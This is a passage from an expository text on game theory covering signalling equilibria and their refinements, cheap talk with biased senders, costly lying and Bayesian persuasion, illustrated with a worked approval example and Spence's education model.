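Here we have to drop the assumption that an indifferent receiver approves. If it always approved, the sender would always claim in the bad state. In the good state the sender earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by claiming, so it always claims. The sender claims in three quarters of cases and the receiver approves 80 percent of those claims, so it approves in 60 percent of all cases.

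| False claim costs | Equilibrium | Sender, good state | Sender, bad state | Receiver, on average | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Separating | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | Semi-separating | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Either | Silence in both states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the semi-separating equilibrium a third of claims are false, and the receiver knows this. The receiver gains nothing on average, since its losses from wrong approvals cancel its gains from right ones. A moderate rise in the cost of false claims doesn't make them rarer, because the receiver's threshold of 2/3 fixes *b*, the probability that the bad-state sender makes a claim, at 1/2. The cost affects only *r*, the probability that the receiver approves a claim. At a cost of 0.9 the bad-state sender would still claim half the time, and the receiver would approve 90 percent of claims. False claims stop only when they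 cost more than approval is worth to the sender.

The last row of the table is an equilibrium at both costs. The sender never claims, because the receiver would take a claim as a sign that the state is bad and would reject. Even sequential equilibrium allows this belief, as it did after the unexpected report in the previous section.

### Who would gain from the unexpected move?

Silence looks implausible as an equilibrium when a false claim costs 1.2, because it relies on the receiver blaming an unexpected claim on the one type of sender that is bound to lose by making it. Kreps and Sobel's survey chapter *Signalling* (1994) traces this kind of argument to Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, turned it into a formal test called the intuitive criterion. The test is applied to an equilibrium and a move that nobody makes in it,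 and has two steps.

1. Exclude every type that would do worse by making the move than it does in equilibrium, even if it received the reply it likes best. Only replies that are optimal for the receiver under some belief count.
2. Suppose the receiver gives the excluded types no weight. If some remaining type would then do better than in equilibrium, whatever the receiver believed about the types that remain, the equilibrium fails.

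Under silence the sender gets 0 in both states. If a false claim costs 1.2, the bad-state sender could get at most −0.2 by claiming, so step 1 excludes the bad state. The receiver must then believe the claim and approve, which gives the good-state sender 0.8, so silence fails the test. If a false claim costs 0.8, the bad-state sender could get as much as 0.2, so step 1 excludes neither state. The receiver may still think the state is bad after a claim, so silence passes.

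Cho and Kreps also proposed a stricter test, D1, which excludes a type if some other type would strictly gain under every reply that would let the first type gain or break even. Suppose a false claim costs 0.8 and the receiver would approve an unexpected claim with probability *r*. The bad-state sender would gain or break even if *r* were at least 0.8, and the good-state sender would gain if *r* were above 0.2. Any *r* that meets the first condition also meets the second, so D1 excludes the bad state. The receiver would then approve the claim and the good-state sender would make it, so the equilibrium in which both stay silent fails the test. It also fails if a false claim costs 1.2, because no reply would then let the bad-state sender gain or break even.

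*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduces a related idea, divinity. As Wolitzky describes it, divinity only stops the probability of the less easily tempted type from rising above the prior, rather than reducing it to zero. This matters in the approval example, where at a cost of 0.8 divinity lets the receiver keep its prior of 1/2 after an unexpected claim. The receiver needs a probability of 2/3 to approve, so it rejects, and the equilibrium with silence survives.

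In Spence's example, the intuitive criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium with a required level of 1, often called the Riley outcome after an economist who had singled it out in 1979. Suppose instead that the required level is 1.5. The low type could earn at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 by choosing level 1.2, which is less than the 1 it already has, so an employer who sees level 1.2 should pay 2. High types would then stop at 1.2, and the same argument rules out every required level above 1. Pooling also fails. If everyone earns 1.5 without education, level 0.75 would give the low type at most 1.25 but the high type up to 1.625, so an employer should attribute that level to a high type. With three or more types, the intuitive criterion is too weak to select the Riley outcome, but D1 selects it for any number of types. Cho and Sobel (1990) extended that result to a wider class of signalling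 games.

### The Stiglitz critique

Cho and Kreps motivated their test with an imaginary speech in which the sender points out that it would have no reason to make this move if it were the other type. They also reported an objection by Joseph Stiglitz. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) works through that objection in Spence's setting.

Suppose only one applicant in ten is a low type, and everyone earns 1.9 without education. At education level 0.15, a low type could get at most 1.85, while a high type could get 1.925. Only the high type could gain from this level, so under the intuitive criterion the employer must treat anyone who chooses it as a high type, and pooling fails. But if high types do choose it, the employer should conclude that applicants without education are low types and pay them 1. Low types would then also choose 0.15, since 1.85 is more than 1. An employer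 who foresees this pays only 1.9 at that level, which leaves a high type with 1.825. That is less than the 1.9 it gets without education, so it has no reason to move.

The mistake is to change the receiver's belief about the unexpected move but not about the expected one. The consequences can be odd. In the Riley outcome the low type earns 1 and the high type 1.5, whereas both would earn 1.9 by pooling. The outcome would be the same if only one applicant in a million were a low type, although with no low types nobody would need to study. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing feature of these results. They also report a broader complaint that the tests assume players can fall back on their equilibrium payoffs even though the equilibrium itself is in doubt.

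In the approval example, the critique doesn't matter at a cost of 1.2. The receiver already rejects after silence, so a lower opinion of silent senders changes nothing, and the bad-state sender would still lose by claiming. At a cost of 0.8, the critique does apply to D1's reasoning. If the receiver were certain that the claim was true, it would always approve, so the bad-state sender would claim too and the certainty would be mistaken. But this doesn't make silence plausible, because when the players allow for false claims, they arrive at the semi-separating equilibrium, where the good-state sender gets 0.6 instead of 0 and the bad-state sender loses nothing.

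One reply is that the tests don't depend on speeches. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed strategic stability, which requires an equilibrium outcome to survive every small disturbance of the players' strategies. Kreps and Sobel report that in finite games, for almost all payoffs, an outcome that fails the intuitive criterion or D1 is not stable. Spence's model has infinitely many education levels, so Kreps and Sobel say the justification applies to it only "in spirit".

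In 2009, Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson offered another explanation for an unexpected claim. As Du describes it in the lecture slides *Signaling Games and Forward Induction* (2023), the receiver supposes the sender is confused about which of several equilibria with the same outcome is being played. Silence is the outcome of many equilibria, in which the receiver would approve an unexpected claim with any probability up to 0.2. A sender that expects a probability of 0.2 is indifferent between claiming and staying silent in the good state, and would lose at least 0.6 by claiming in the bad state. This confusion can therefore explain a claim only if the state is good, which rules out silence at both costs.

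One can also change the game so that the receiver can't make empty threats. Wolitzky describes a version by Tommaso Denti in which observing the sender's move is costly to the receiver. He applies it to Cho and Kreps's best-known example, where a sender chooses beer or quiche for breakfast and a bully then decides whether to fight. The bully wants to fight only weak senders, who are one in ten. Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. In one equilibrium everyone eats quiche, because the bully would take a beer drinker to be weak. If watching breakfast has any cost, a bully who expects only quiche won't watch, so strong senders can safely drink beer and the equilibrium fails. The same change does not rule out the silent equilibrium in the approval example. A receiver that expects no claims doesn't look for any and rejects everything, so the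 sender gains nothing by making one.

### Beliefs that come from experience

Economists can study beliefs about signals that are never sent in equilibrium by modelling how players learn what to expect. Players experiment while they are learning, so every signal is sent occasionally. In Fudenberg and He's *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017), young senders try unusual signals to find out how receivers respond. Some types have more to gain from these experiments and make them more often, which limits what experienced receivers can believe about who sent an unusual signal. Their *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) adds the assumption that players know each other's payoffs, which tightens the limits.

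Clark and Fudenberg (2021), in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, get stronger results by letting senders actually make the speeches. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers repeatedly meet at random. A sender can attach a free message to its move, such as "I am doing this and the state is good". The receiver responds and then learns the truth. The two key assumptions are that senders play many more times than receivers, as firms do compared with the people they hire, and that receivers trust a message until they have personally met a sender for whom it was false.

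This result applies directly to the approval example. Suppose a false claim costs 0.8 and nearly all experienced senders stay silent. Then receivers must approve a claim no more than 20 percent of the time, or good-state senders would have discovered that claiming is worthwhile. At that rate a false claim costs more than it gains, so experienced bad-state senders don't make one. Most receivers only ever meet experienced senders, so few have heard a false claim. Receivers who haven't heard one trust the message and approve, which pushes the approval rate above 20 percent, so the silence can't last.

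Clark and Fudenberg prove that this kind of learning leads to the same outcomes as D1 whenever all types of sender rank the receiver's replies, and mixtures of them, in the same way. This condition holds in the approval example and for Spence's applicants, who all want higher wages. In other games the outcomes can differ, because receivers may have had different experiences. In one of their examples, both types of sender stay out of a market because half the receivers would reply in a way that hurts the first type and half in a way that hurts the second. No single belief would make both replies optimal, so this outcome is not a PBE, but it can persist under learning.

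The intuitive criterion depends on receivers giving new claims the benefit of the doubt. Clark and Fudenberg give an example in which one type would always lose by making a certain move, and the other would gain by making it if receivers recognised its type. This is the approval example with a false claim costing 1.2, where the case against silence seemed strongest. If receivers begin by distrusting everyone who makes the move, whatever message comes with it, both types can avoid it permanently, because senders soon stop trying it and few receivers see evidence that would change their minds.

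In Spence's model, the learning model agrees with D1, so it also has the odd result of favouring the Riley outcome when low types are very rare. It addresses the complaint that the reasoning is inconsistent, but not the objection to the conclusion.

### Comparing whole equilibria

Zeng responds to the Stiglitz critique by comparing whole equilibria, so that the receiver never combines beliefs from different ones. A rival equilibrium is "more persuasive" than the current one if, for some message sent in it, at least one type that sends the message is better off than in the current equilibrium and the others that send it are at least as well off. It is also more persuasive if some of the others would lose by switching but would follow anyway once the rest had left. The most persuasive equilibrium is more persuasive than every other one that gives the sender different payoffs.

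In Spence's two-type example, let *q* be the share of low types. The high type gets 2 − *q* if both types pool at zero education, and 1.5 in the Riley outcome. Zeng's criterion selects pooling if *q* is at most 1/2 and the Riley outcome otherwise.

In the approval example, Zeng's criterion selects the separating equilibrium when a false claim costs 1.2 and the semi-separating one when it costs 0.8, because the good-state sender does better than in the equilibrium without claims and the bad-state sender does no worse. It disagrees with the older tests, the intuitive criterion and D1, if we raise the prior on the good state to 4/5. There is then an equilibrium where the receiver approves without any claim, which gives the sender 1 in both states. The separating equilibrium still exists when a false claim costs 1.2. The good-state sender makes a claim at a cost of 0.2 because the receiver would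 take silence as proof that the state is bad. The older tests can't remove this equilibrium because both claims and silence occur in it, so no move is unexpected. Zeng's criterion removes it because the sender in either state prefers the equilibrium where the receiver approves after silence.

His three-type example shows how one type's decision to study can lead another to study. Productivity is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, and education costs *e* divided by productivity. If nobody studies, everyone earns 2.1. In another equilibrium, the middle and high types both study to about level 1.69, just enough to deter the low type from studying, and earn a wage of 2.69. Net of education costs, the high type gets 2.13, which is more than without education, and the middle type gets 1.85, which is less. But once the high type studies, the average productivity of those without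 education is 1.36, so the middle type studies too. The logic is the same as in Grossman's boxes of apples.

The criterion therefore selects an outcome in which the high type gains 0.03, the middle type loses 0.25 and the low type loses 1.1. Average earnings net of education costs fall from 2.1 to about 1.7. Zeng proves that in a broad class of games like Spence's, the criterion selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. The criterion avoids the inconsistency Stiglitz pointed out but doesn't prevent wasteful signalling.

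The criterion also doesn't always give an answer. In one of Zeng's examples, the sender has two messages and two types, and both players do best if exactly one type uses the second message. It can be either type, as long as the players agree on which. Each of the two separating equilibria is more persuasive than the other. Zeng suggests that the players may then settle for pooling on the first message, the least persuasive equilibrium, because its meaning is not in dispute.

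## What can be conveyed when talk is free?

Under cheap talk, the sender can send the same messages in every state, and they matter only through the receiver's reply.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which talk conveys nothing. Suppose the sender picks its message by tossing a coin, whatever the state. The receiver then learns nothing from the message and does best to ignore it, so the sender has no reason to stop tossing the coin.

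In the approval example, free talk never produces approval. The sender wants approval in both states, so in each state it sends only messages with the highest chance of approval. Every message in use must therefore have the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the receiver's belief in the good state would have to be at least 2/3 after each of them. But beliefs that follow Bayes' rule average out to the prior, which is 1/2, so they can't all be 2/3 or more.

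Wolitzky's notes on cheap talk, *Lecture 4* (2024), list this among the cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Talk can convey information when the two players' interests partly agree, and the agreement needed can be small. For example, a seller who only wants to make a sale can sometimes credibly tell a buyer which of two products is better.

### A sender that wants slightly more

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Crawford and Sobel (1982), presents the standard model of partial agreement. In its best-known case, the state *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees *t* and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses a number *a*. The receiver loses (*a* − *t*)² and the sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so the receiver wants *a* to equal *t* and the sender wants it to be higher by *b*, the sender's bias. For example, the sender might be a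 department head who knows what share of a fund a project needs and always wants a little more.

If *b* is 0.04 and the receiver believes exact figures, a sender that needs 0.50 would ask for 0.54. If the receiver subtracted 0.04 from every request, the sender would ask for 0.58. No discount solves the problem, because the sender can always pick the message that leads to the number it prefers.

Full honesty fails here because the sender can exaggerate slightly. In an example from Wolitzky, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 prefers to pass for 1/4, which misses its ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would land further from the sender's ideal than the truth, and the sender would report honestly.

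When the state can be any number, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains it. Given two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses, a sender in state *t* prefers the one closer to its ideal, *t* + *b*. It therefore prefers the lower action when *t* is below some cutoff and the higher one when *t* is above it, so the states that lead to each action form an interval.

The intervals have to satisfy one condition. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three boundaries in a row. On learning that the state lies between *x* and *y*, the receiver chooses the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2, and for the next interval it chooses (*y* + *z*)/2. A sender exactly at *y* must be indifferent between these actions, or senders just to one side of *y* would switch. Its ideal, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

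*y* + *b* = ½ [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*

so each interval is longer than the one before by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

With *b* = 0.04, the left side is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so there can be at most four intervals. The first then has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before it.

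| State | Length of interval | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

A sender at 0.18 wants 0.22, which is halfway between 0.095 and 0.345, so the sender is indifferent between those two actions. High claims are the vaguest because the sender is always tempted to overstate. When the bias *b* reaches 1/4, two intervals no longer fit and only babbling remains. Even when *b* is one thousandth, there can be at most 22 intervals.

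### What the bias costs each side

Within an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the receiver's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all intervals. The sender's expected loss is larger by *b*², because the receiver's errors average zero within each interval. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to test language models and calculates both losses for several biases.

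| Bias | Most intervals | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if the receiver knew the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 1/2 and has an expected loss of 0.0833. With a bias of 0.04, talk removes most of that loss, but the receiver's typical error (the square root of its expected loss) is about 0.115, almost three times the bias. The sender would also benefit if the receiver knew the state, losing about a ninth as much at this bias. But it cannot commit to honesty, because once it has seen the state it would rather exaggerate.

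The receiver could also let the sender decide. The sender would choose *t* + *b*, and the receiver's loss would be *b*², or 0.0016 instead of 0.0132. According to Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision-maker prefers cheap talk to handing over the decision only if the conflict of interest is large enough. With these payoffs the bias has to exceed about 0.29, and at that level talk conveys nothing. But the receiver must be unable to take the decision back, because once the sender has chosen *t* + *b*, the receiver can work out *t* and would want to change the choice.

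### Why beliefs about unexpected messages don't matter

With a bias of 0.04 there are also equilibria with one, two and three intervals, in which the receiver loses 0.0833, 0.0224 and 0.0135 respectively, so the fourth interval adds very little. Restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected move, which removed unwanted equilibria in earlier sections, removes none of these.

Any cheap-talk equilibrium can be turned into one with the same outcomes and no unused messages. If a message is unused, every sender who would have sent some other particular message can instead toss a coin to choose between the two. Both messages then come from the same states in the same proportions, so the receiver draws the same conclusion from each and responds in the same way. Senders are willing to do this because both messages are free. The construction fails in Spence's model because education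 is costly, so a worker would not randomise between two levels of education that lead to the same wage.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, point out that sequential equilibrium, the intuitive criterion and even strategic stability exclude no outcome in cheap-talk games. Agnostic sequential equilibrium rules out the equilibrium in which nobody attaches a free report, but not its outcome. If the sender tosses a coin over whether to attach a report, reports are no longer unexpected, and the receiver can still reject everything in equilibrium.

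### Choosing among the equilibria

Crawford and Sobel suggested that players would settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because it is best for both on average before the sender learns the state. Once the sender knows the state, however, it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. For example, a sender with a bias of 0.04 in state 0.46 wants the receiver to choose 0.5, which is what the receiver chooses under babbling. In the four-interval equilibrium, the receiver chooses 0.345.

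Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, starts from the fact that people already share a language. Farrell assumes that for any set of states there is an unused message, called a neologism, whose literal meaning is "the state is in this set". A neologism is credible if the senders who would gain from being believed, rather than playing the equilibrium, are exactly those whose state is in the set. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism is credible.

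The test works well when interests coincide. In one of Blume and colleagues' examples, two states are equally likely, and each has an action that gives both players 3 in that state and 0 in the other. A safe action always gives both players 2. If the sender babbles, the receiver takes the safe action. But if the sender says "it is the first state", only a sender in the first state gains by being believed, so the receiver should believe it, and babbling fails the test. In the approval example, babbling passes, because a sender in the bad state would also gain if the receiver believed that the state was good.

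In the model with intervals, however, the test rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. With the four intervals above, for example, a receiver that believed the claim "the state is above 0.783" would choose 0.892. The claim is credible because the senders who prefer 0.892 to 0.755, the response to the old top message, are exactly those above 0.783. But if those senders made the claim, the old top message would come only from states between 0.51 and 0.783, and the receiver would answer it with about 0.647 instead of 0.755. Senders slightly below 0.783 would then make the new claim too, and it would no longer be true. Stiglitz found the same mistake in the intuitive criterion.

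*Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990) proposed a related test, announcement-proofness, in three versions of increasing strictness. It also relies on messages with literal meanings and, according to *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008), also rejects every equilibrium of the interval model when the model has more than one.

Chen and colleagues' own condition, "no incentive to separate" (NITS), concerns only the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies it if a sender in state 0 does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew the state. With a bias of 0.04, this sender wants the receiver to choose 0.04, but a receiver that knew the state would choose 0, missing by 0.04. With four intervals the receiver chooses 0.005, which misses by 0.035, so the sender would not want to reveal the state. With three intervals the receiver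 chooses 0.087, which misses by 0.047, so the sender would rather reveal it. The miss is larger still with two intervals or babbling, so only the equilibrium with four intervals satisfies NITS.

The general reason in this model is that a sender in state 0 wants to confess if the first interval is longer than 4*b*, which is exactly when one more interval would fit. This gives the condition an advantage over neologism-proofness. If the receiver believes the confession, the players can move to an equilibrium with one more interval, whereas they have no equilibrium to move to if the receiver believes the claim "above 0.783".

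It also seems reasonable to believe a confession, since the sender normally wants to appear higher than it is. Chen and colleagues add that the condition must hold if the sender can prove that the state is no higher than its true value. A committee, for instance, can stay in its room after it has finished deliberating, so the time of its announcement proves only the longest it could have deliberated. If the sender could instead prove that the state was no *lower* than its true value, all the intervals would unravel, as in Grossman's boxes of apples.

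Chen and colleagues also derive the condition from small departures from the model. In one version, a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe them. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these departures shrink to nothing, only equilibria that satisfy the condition remain, provided that the message never falls as the state rises (and, in the second version, that the action never falls as the message rises). Without this restriction, every equilibrium can survive the first kind of departure in a version of the game with finitely many states, messages and actions.

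*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) requires such ordered strategies from the start. It shows that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies then leaves a single equilibrium, and that players who keep adjusting to each other's last strategy reach the same one. But requiring ordered strategies already assumes much of what a common language provides. NITS can leave several equilibria for other distributions and payoffs, and it needs a clear lowest state, which some games lack.

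None of these tests of outcomes determines what words mean. For any equilibrium in which "high" means high and "low" means low, there is another with the same outcomes in which the two words swap meanings.

### Asking more than one sender

When two senders both know the state *t*, the receiver can compare their reports. Suppose both senders want the receiver to choose a number higher than *t*, and the receiver chooses the lower of the two numbers they report. If one sender tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver ignores the higher number. Both may as well be honest, and then the receiver learns the state.

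Off-path beliefs matter again here because the two reports never differ in equilibrium. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, treats these beliefs as the weak point. In a 1999 draft, he tests them by supposing that each sender has a small chance of observing a random number instead of the state. With the uniform state used above, a receiver that sees two different reports should conclude that one sender is mistaken, equally likely to be either, and choose the number halfway between them. A sender can then get its ideal, *t* + *b*, by reporting *t* + 2*b* when the other reports *t*, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

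Battaglini's main result is that the problem disappears if the state has two dimensions. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst only how much the military needs and the right-wing analyst only how much education needs. If the needs are *e* and *m* and the policymaker spends *E* and *M*, the left-wing analyst loses

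(*E* − *e* − *x*)² + (*M* − *m*)²

where *x* is the analyst's bias. This analyst's report affects only *M*, and the best *M* from its point of view is *m*, however large *x* is. The same holds for the right-wing analyst and education, so both tell the truth. Any pair of reports describes a possible state, so there is no surprise to interpret. The construction works whenever the two biases do not point along the same line.

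Battaglini's draft opens with the 1977 debate on the US Clean Air Act. Environmentalists presented evidence on health, and opponents talked about jobs. The example fits the theory badly, because in the theory the House would listen to each lobby on the subject where that lobby had no reason to mislead.

Ambrus and Takahashi show that the result also depends on the state being unbounded. If spending can't be negative and the budget is fixed, the two reports may add up to more than the budget. The policymaker then knows that somebody has lied but not who, and again needs an off-path belief. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that large biases allow full revelation only if they point in similar directions. If the set of states has a smooth edge and similar reports must lead to similar beliefs, full revelation is impossible in two dimensions, however small the biases, unless the biases point in the same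 direction.

Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, excludes equilibria that need the senders to coordinate closely, and finds that the remaining equilibria never reveal everything. The receiver still benefits from consulting several senders, preferably with small and opposite biases.

### When lying costs a little

Kartik adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. Each message has a literal meaning, "the state is *s*", and the sender's cost grows with the distance between *s* and the true state.

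Exaggeration then becomes normal. Suppose that claiming *s* in state *t* costs the sender *k*(*s* − *t*)² and that the state has no upper limit. In one equilibrium the sender always overstates by *b*/*k* and the receiver subtracts that amount. Raising the claim slightly further would benefit the sender at a rate of 2*b* by moving the action closer to its ideal, but would raise the cost of lying at the same rate, 2*k* × *b*/*k*. With a bias of 0.04 and *k* = 1/2, every claim is 0.08 too high. The receiver learns the state exactly for any *k* > 0, however small. The sender can't stop exaggerating, because the receiver would still subtract 0.08 from an honest claim. The sender therefore bears a cost of *b*²/*k* without deceiving the receiver, and this cost rises as *k* falls because the overstatement grows.

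If the state can't exceed 1, inflated claims reach the top of the scale before the state does. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, senders in low states make inflated claims that still reveal the state, while senders in high states pool on the highest messages. The sender comes close to telling the truth as the penalty for lying becomes very large, and more and more states share the top messages as it approaches zero.

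In the approval example, a small cost has much less effect. In the semi-separating equilibrium of the previous section, the cost of a false claim affects only how often the receiver approves. If a false claim costs 0.1 and a true one costs nothing, the receiver approves 10 percent of claims, or 7.5 percent of all cases. As the cost falls to zero, the approval rate does too. The interval model gives better results because its sender wants an action only slightly higher than the receiver does, rather than the highest possible one.

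## What does a sender gain by committing in advance to what will be disclosed?

Both players in the interval model would do better if the sender could commit to being honest. Suppose that, before seeing the state, the sender can order a test whose result the receiver will also see. The sender's expected loss is still the receiver's plus the fixed amount *b*², whichever test it orders. The sender therefore wants the receiver's errors to be as small as possible, and orders a test that reveals the state exactly.

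A committed sender doesn't always reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow model what it reveals, and call this Bayesian persuasion. In their model, the sender can pick any experiment at no cost, and the receiver sees which one it picked. Chance then draws the state and the signal, and the receiver sees the signal and acts.

### The best experiment in the approval example

Let *g* and *b* be the probabilities that the experiment reports "good" in the good and the bad state. The receiver approves after "good" if *g*/(*g* + *b*) is at least 2/3, which means *b* can be at most half of *g*. The sender wants as many "good" reports as this limit allows, so it sets *g* = 1 and *b* = 1/2. The experiment then reports "good" in three quarters of cases, and the receiver approves all of them. A "bad" report proves the state is bad.

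The receiver knows that a third of the approvals are wrong. The semi-separating equilibrium has the same share of false claims, but there the receiver has to reject some claims to keep the sender from making more false ones. A committed sender can't make more false claims, so the receiver can approve every "good" report.

| Rules | Approval | Sender, on average | Receiver, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
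| Free talk | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| False claim costs 1.2, separating equilibrium | 50% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sender may be silent but may not lie | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False claim costs 0.8, semi-separating equilibrium | 60% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Commitment to an experiment | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

Kamenica's survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) gives grading as a practical example. A school may know exactly how able each student is, but if it has many students and publishes its grading policy, the policy works like an experiment. If half the students are able and employers hire anyone they believe is able with probability at least 2/3, the school does best to give an A to every able student and to half of the others.

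Commitment is most plausible where somebody enforces it. Medical journals, for example, require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. In the approval example, the sender would not want to run another public test after seeing the result, because a "bad" result makes the state certain and, after a "good" one, more evidence could only lose it the approval. But a sender that can run extra experiments in secret and publish only some of them may do worse than the committed sender, as Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*.

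### Choosing beliefs instead of experiments

There are infinitely many experiments, and comparing them one by one is impractical in larger problems. Kamenica and Gentzkow instead treat the sender as choosing a distribution over the receiver's posterior beliefs.

The receiver's beliefs after each signal, weighted by how often that signal occurs, must average to the prior. For any signal *s*, P(*s*) × P(good | *s*) is the probability that the state is good and the signal is *s*. Summing over all signals gives the prior probability that the state is good. In the best experiment above, the average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

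Bayes' rule puts no other restriction on the beliefs. If a set of beliefs averages to the prior, some experiment produces it, and the experiment's probabilities are

P(*s* | state) = P(state | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(state)

Suppose the sender wants the receiver to hold a belief of 2/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. Under the formula, the sender reports "good" with probability (2/3 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 1 in the good state and (1/3 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 1/2 in the bad state.

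No set of rules can produce more than 75 percent approval, because the receiver's beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2. The receiver approves only at beliefs of 2/3 or more, so approving more than three quarters of the time would make the average exceed 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication.

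We can find the best set of beliefs by graphing *v*(*p*), the sender's payoff when the receiver believes with probability *p* that the state is good. Here *v* is 0 when *p* is below 2/3 and 1 otherwise. We then draw a straight line between two points on the graph, one at a belief below the prior and one at a belief above it. An experiment that produces these two beliefs gives the sender an expected payoff equal to the line's height at the prior.

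The sender's best available payoff, plotted against the prior, is a curve called the concave closure of *v*. It is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that is nowhere below *v*. In the approval example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 2/3 and then stays flat. The best payoff is therefore 3*p*/2 for priors up to 2/3, which is 3/4 at a prior of 1/2 and 0.15 at a prior of 1/10.

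The graph gives a complete solution only when there are two or three states. The principle still holds with more states, but Kamenica reports that computing the best experiment is generally very hard.

### When does persuasion help the sender?

The sender gains exactly when the concave closure lies above *v* at the prior. If *v* is concave, the sender can't do better than disclosing nothing, and if *v* is convex (never bends downwards), full disclosure is best.

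In the approval example, the sender gains at any prior between 0 and 2/3. Good news wins approval, and bad news does the sender no harm because the receiver was going to reject anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend this reasoning to any receiver with finitely many actions. The sender gains if there is some news it would want to pass on and the receiver strictly prefers its current choice, so that slightly bad news doesn't change that choice.

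Kamenica describes a speed-trap model by Edward Lazear that has the same structure. Suppose 20 police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine is twice what a driver gains by speeding for a mile. Drivers slow down wherever the chance of a trap is at least 1/2. If the officers always watch the same 20 miles, drivers obey the limit only there. If the officers spread out at random over the whole road, the chance is 1/5 everywhere and nobody slows down. The best policy is to announce which 40 miles may be watched and watch a random half of them each day, which makes drivers obey on all 40.

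Sometimes the sender does best by disclosing everything or nothing. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can fund a study that a politician will read. The politician sets policy at the best estimate of what is good for society. When the socially ideal policy rises by 1, the lobbyist wants the actual policy to rise by only α. A fully informed politician raises it by 1, which is 1 − α more than the lobbyist wants, while an uninformed politician doesn't change it, which is α less than the lobbyist wants. The lobbyist therefore funds a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. How extreme a policy the lobbyist favours on average doesn't matter, because no study can change the average policy.

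Industry-funded studies nevertheless tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyists can distort the results, or the lobbyists' payoffs differ from those in the example.

A sender may disclose less when its interests are closer to the receiver's. If the receiver lost 1.5 instead of 2 from a wrong approval, it would approve at a belief of 0.6, and the sender would report "good" in two thirds of the bad cases instead of half. If the receiver lost only 1, it would approve at its prior belief, and the sender would disclose nothing.

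### What the receiver gets

Under the sender's best experiment, the receiver's average payoff in the approval example is 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0, the same as with no information. The judge in the courtroom example is likewise indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a firm that decides what buyers can learn from trying its product. The firm does best when the trial shows some customers that they should not buy and leaves the others just willing to buy, so buyers as a group gain nothing from the market.

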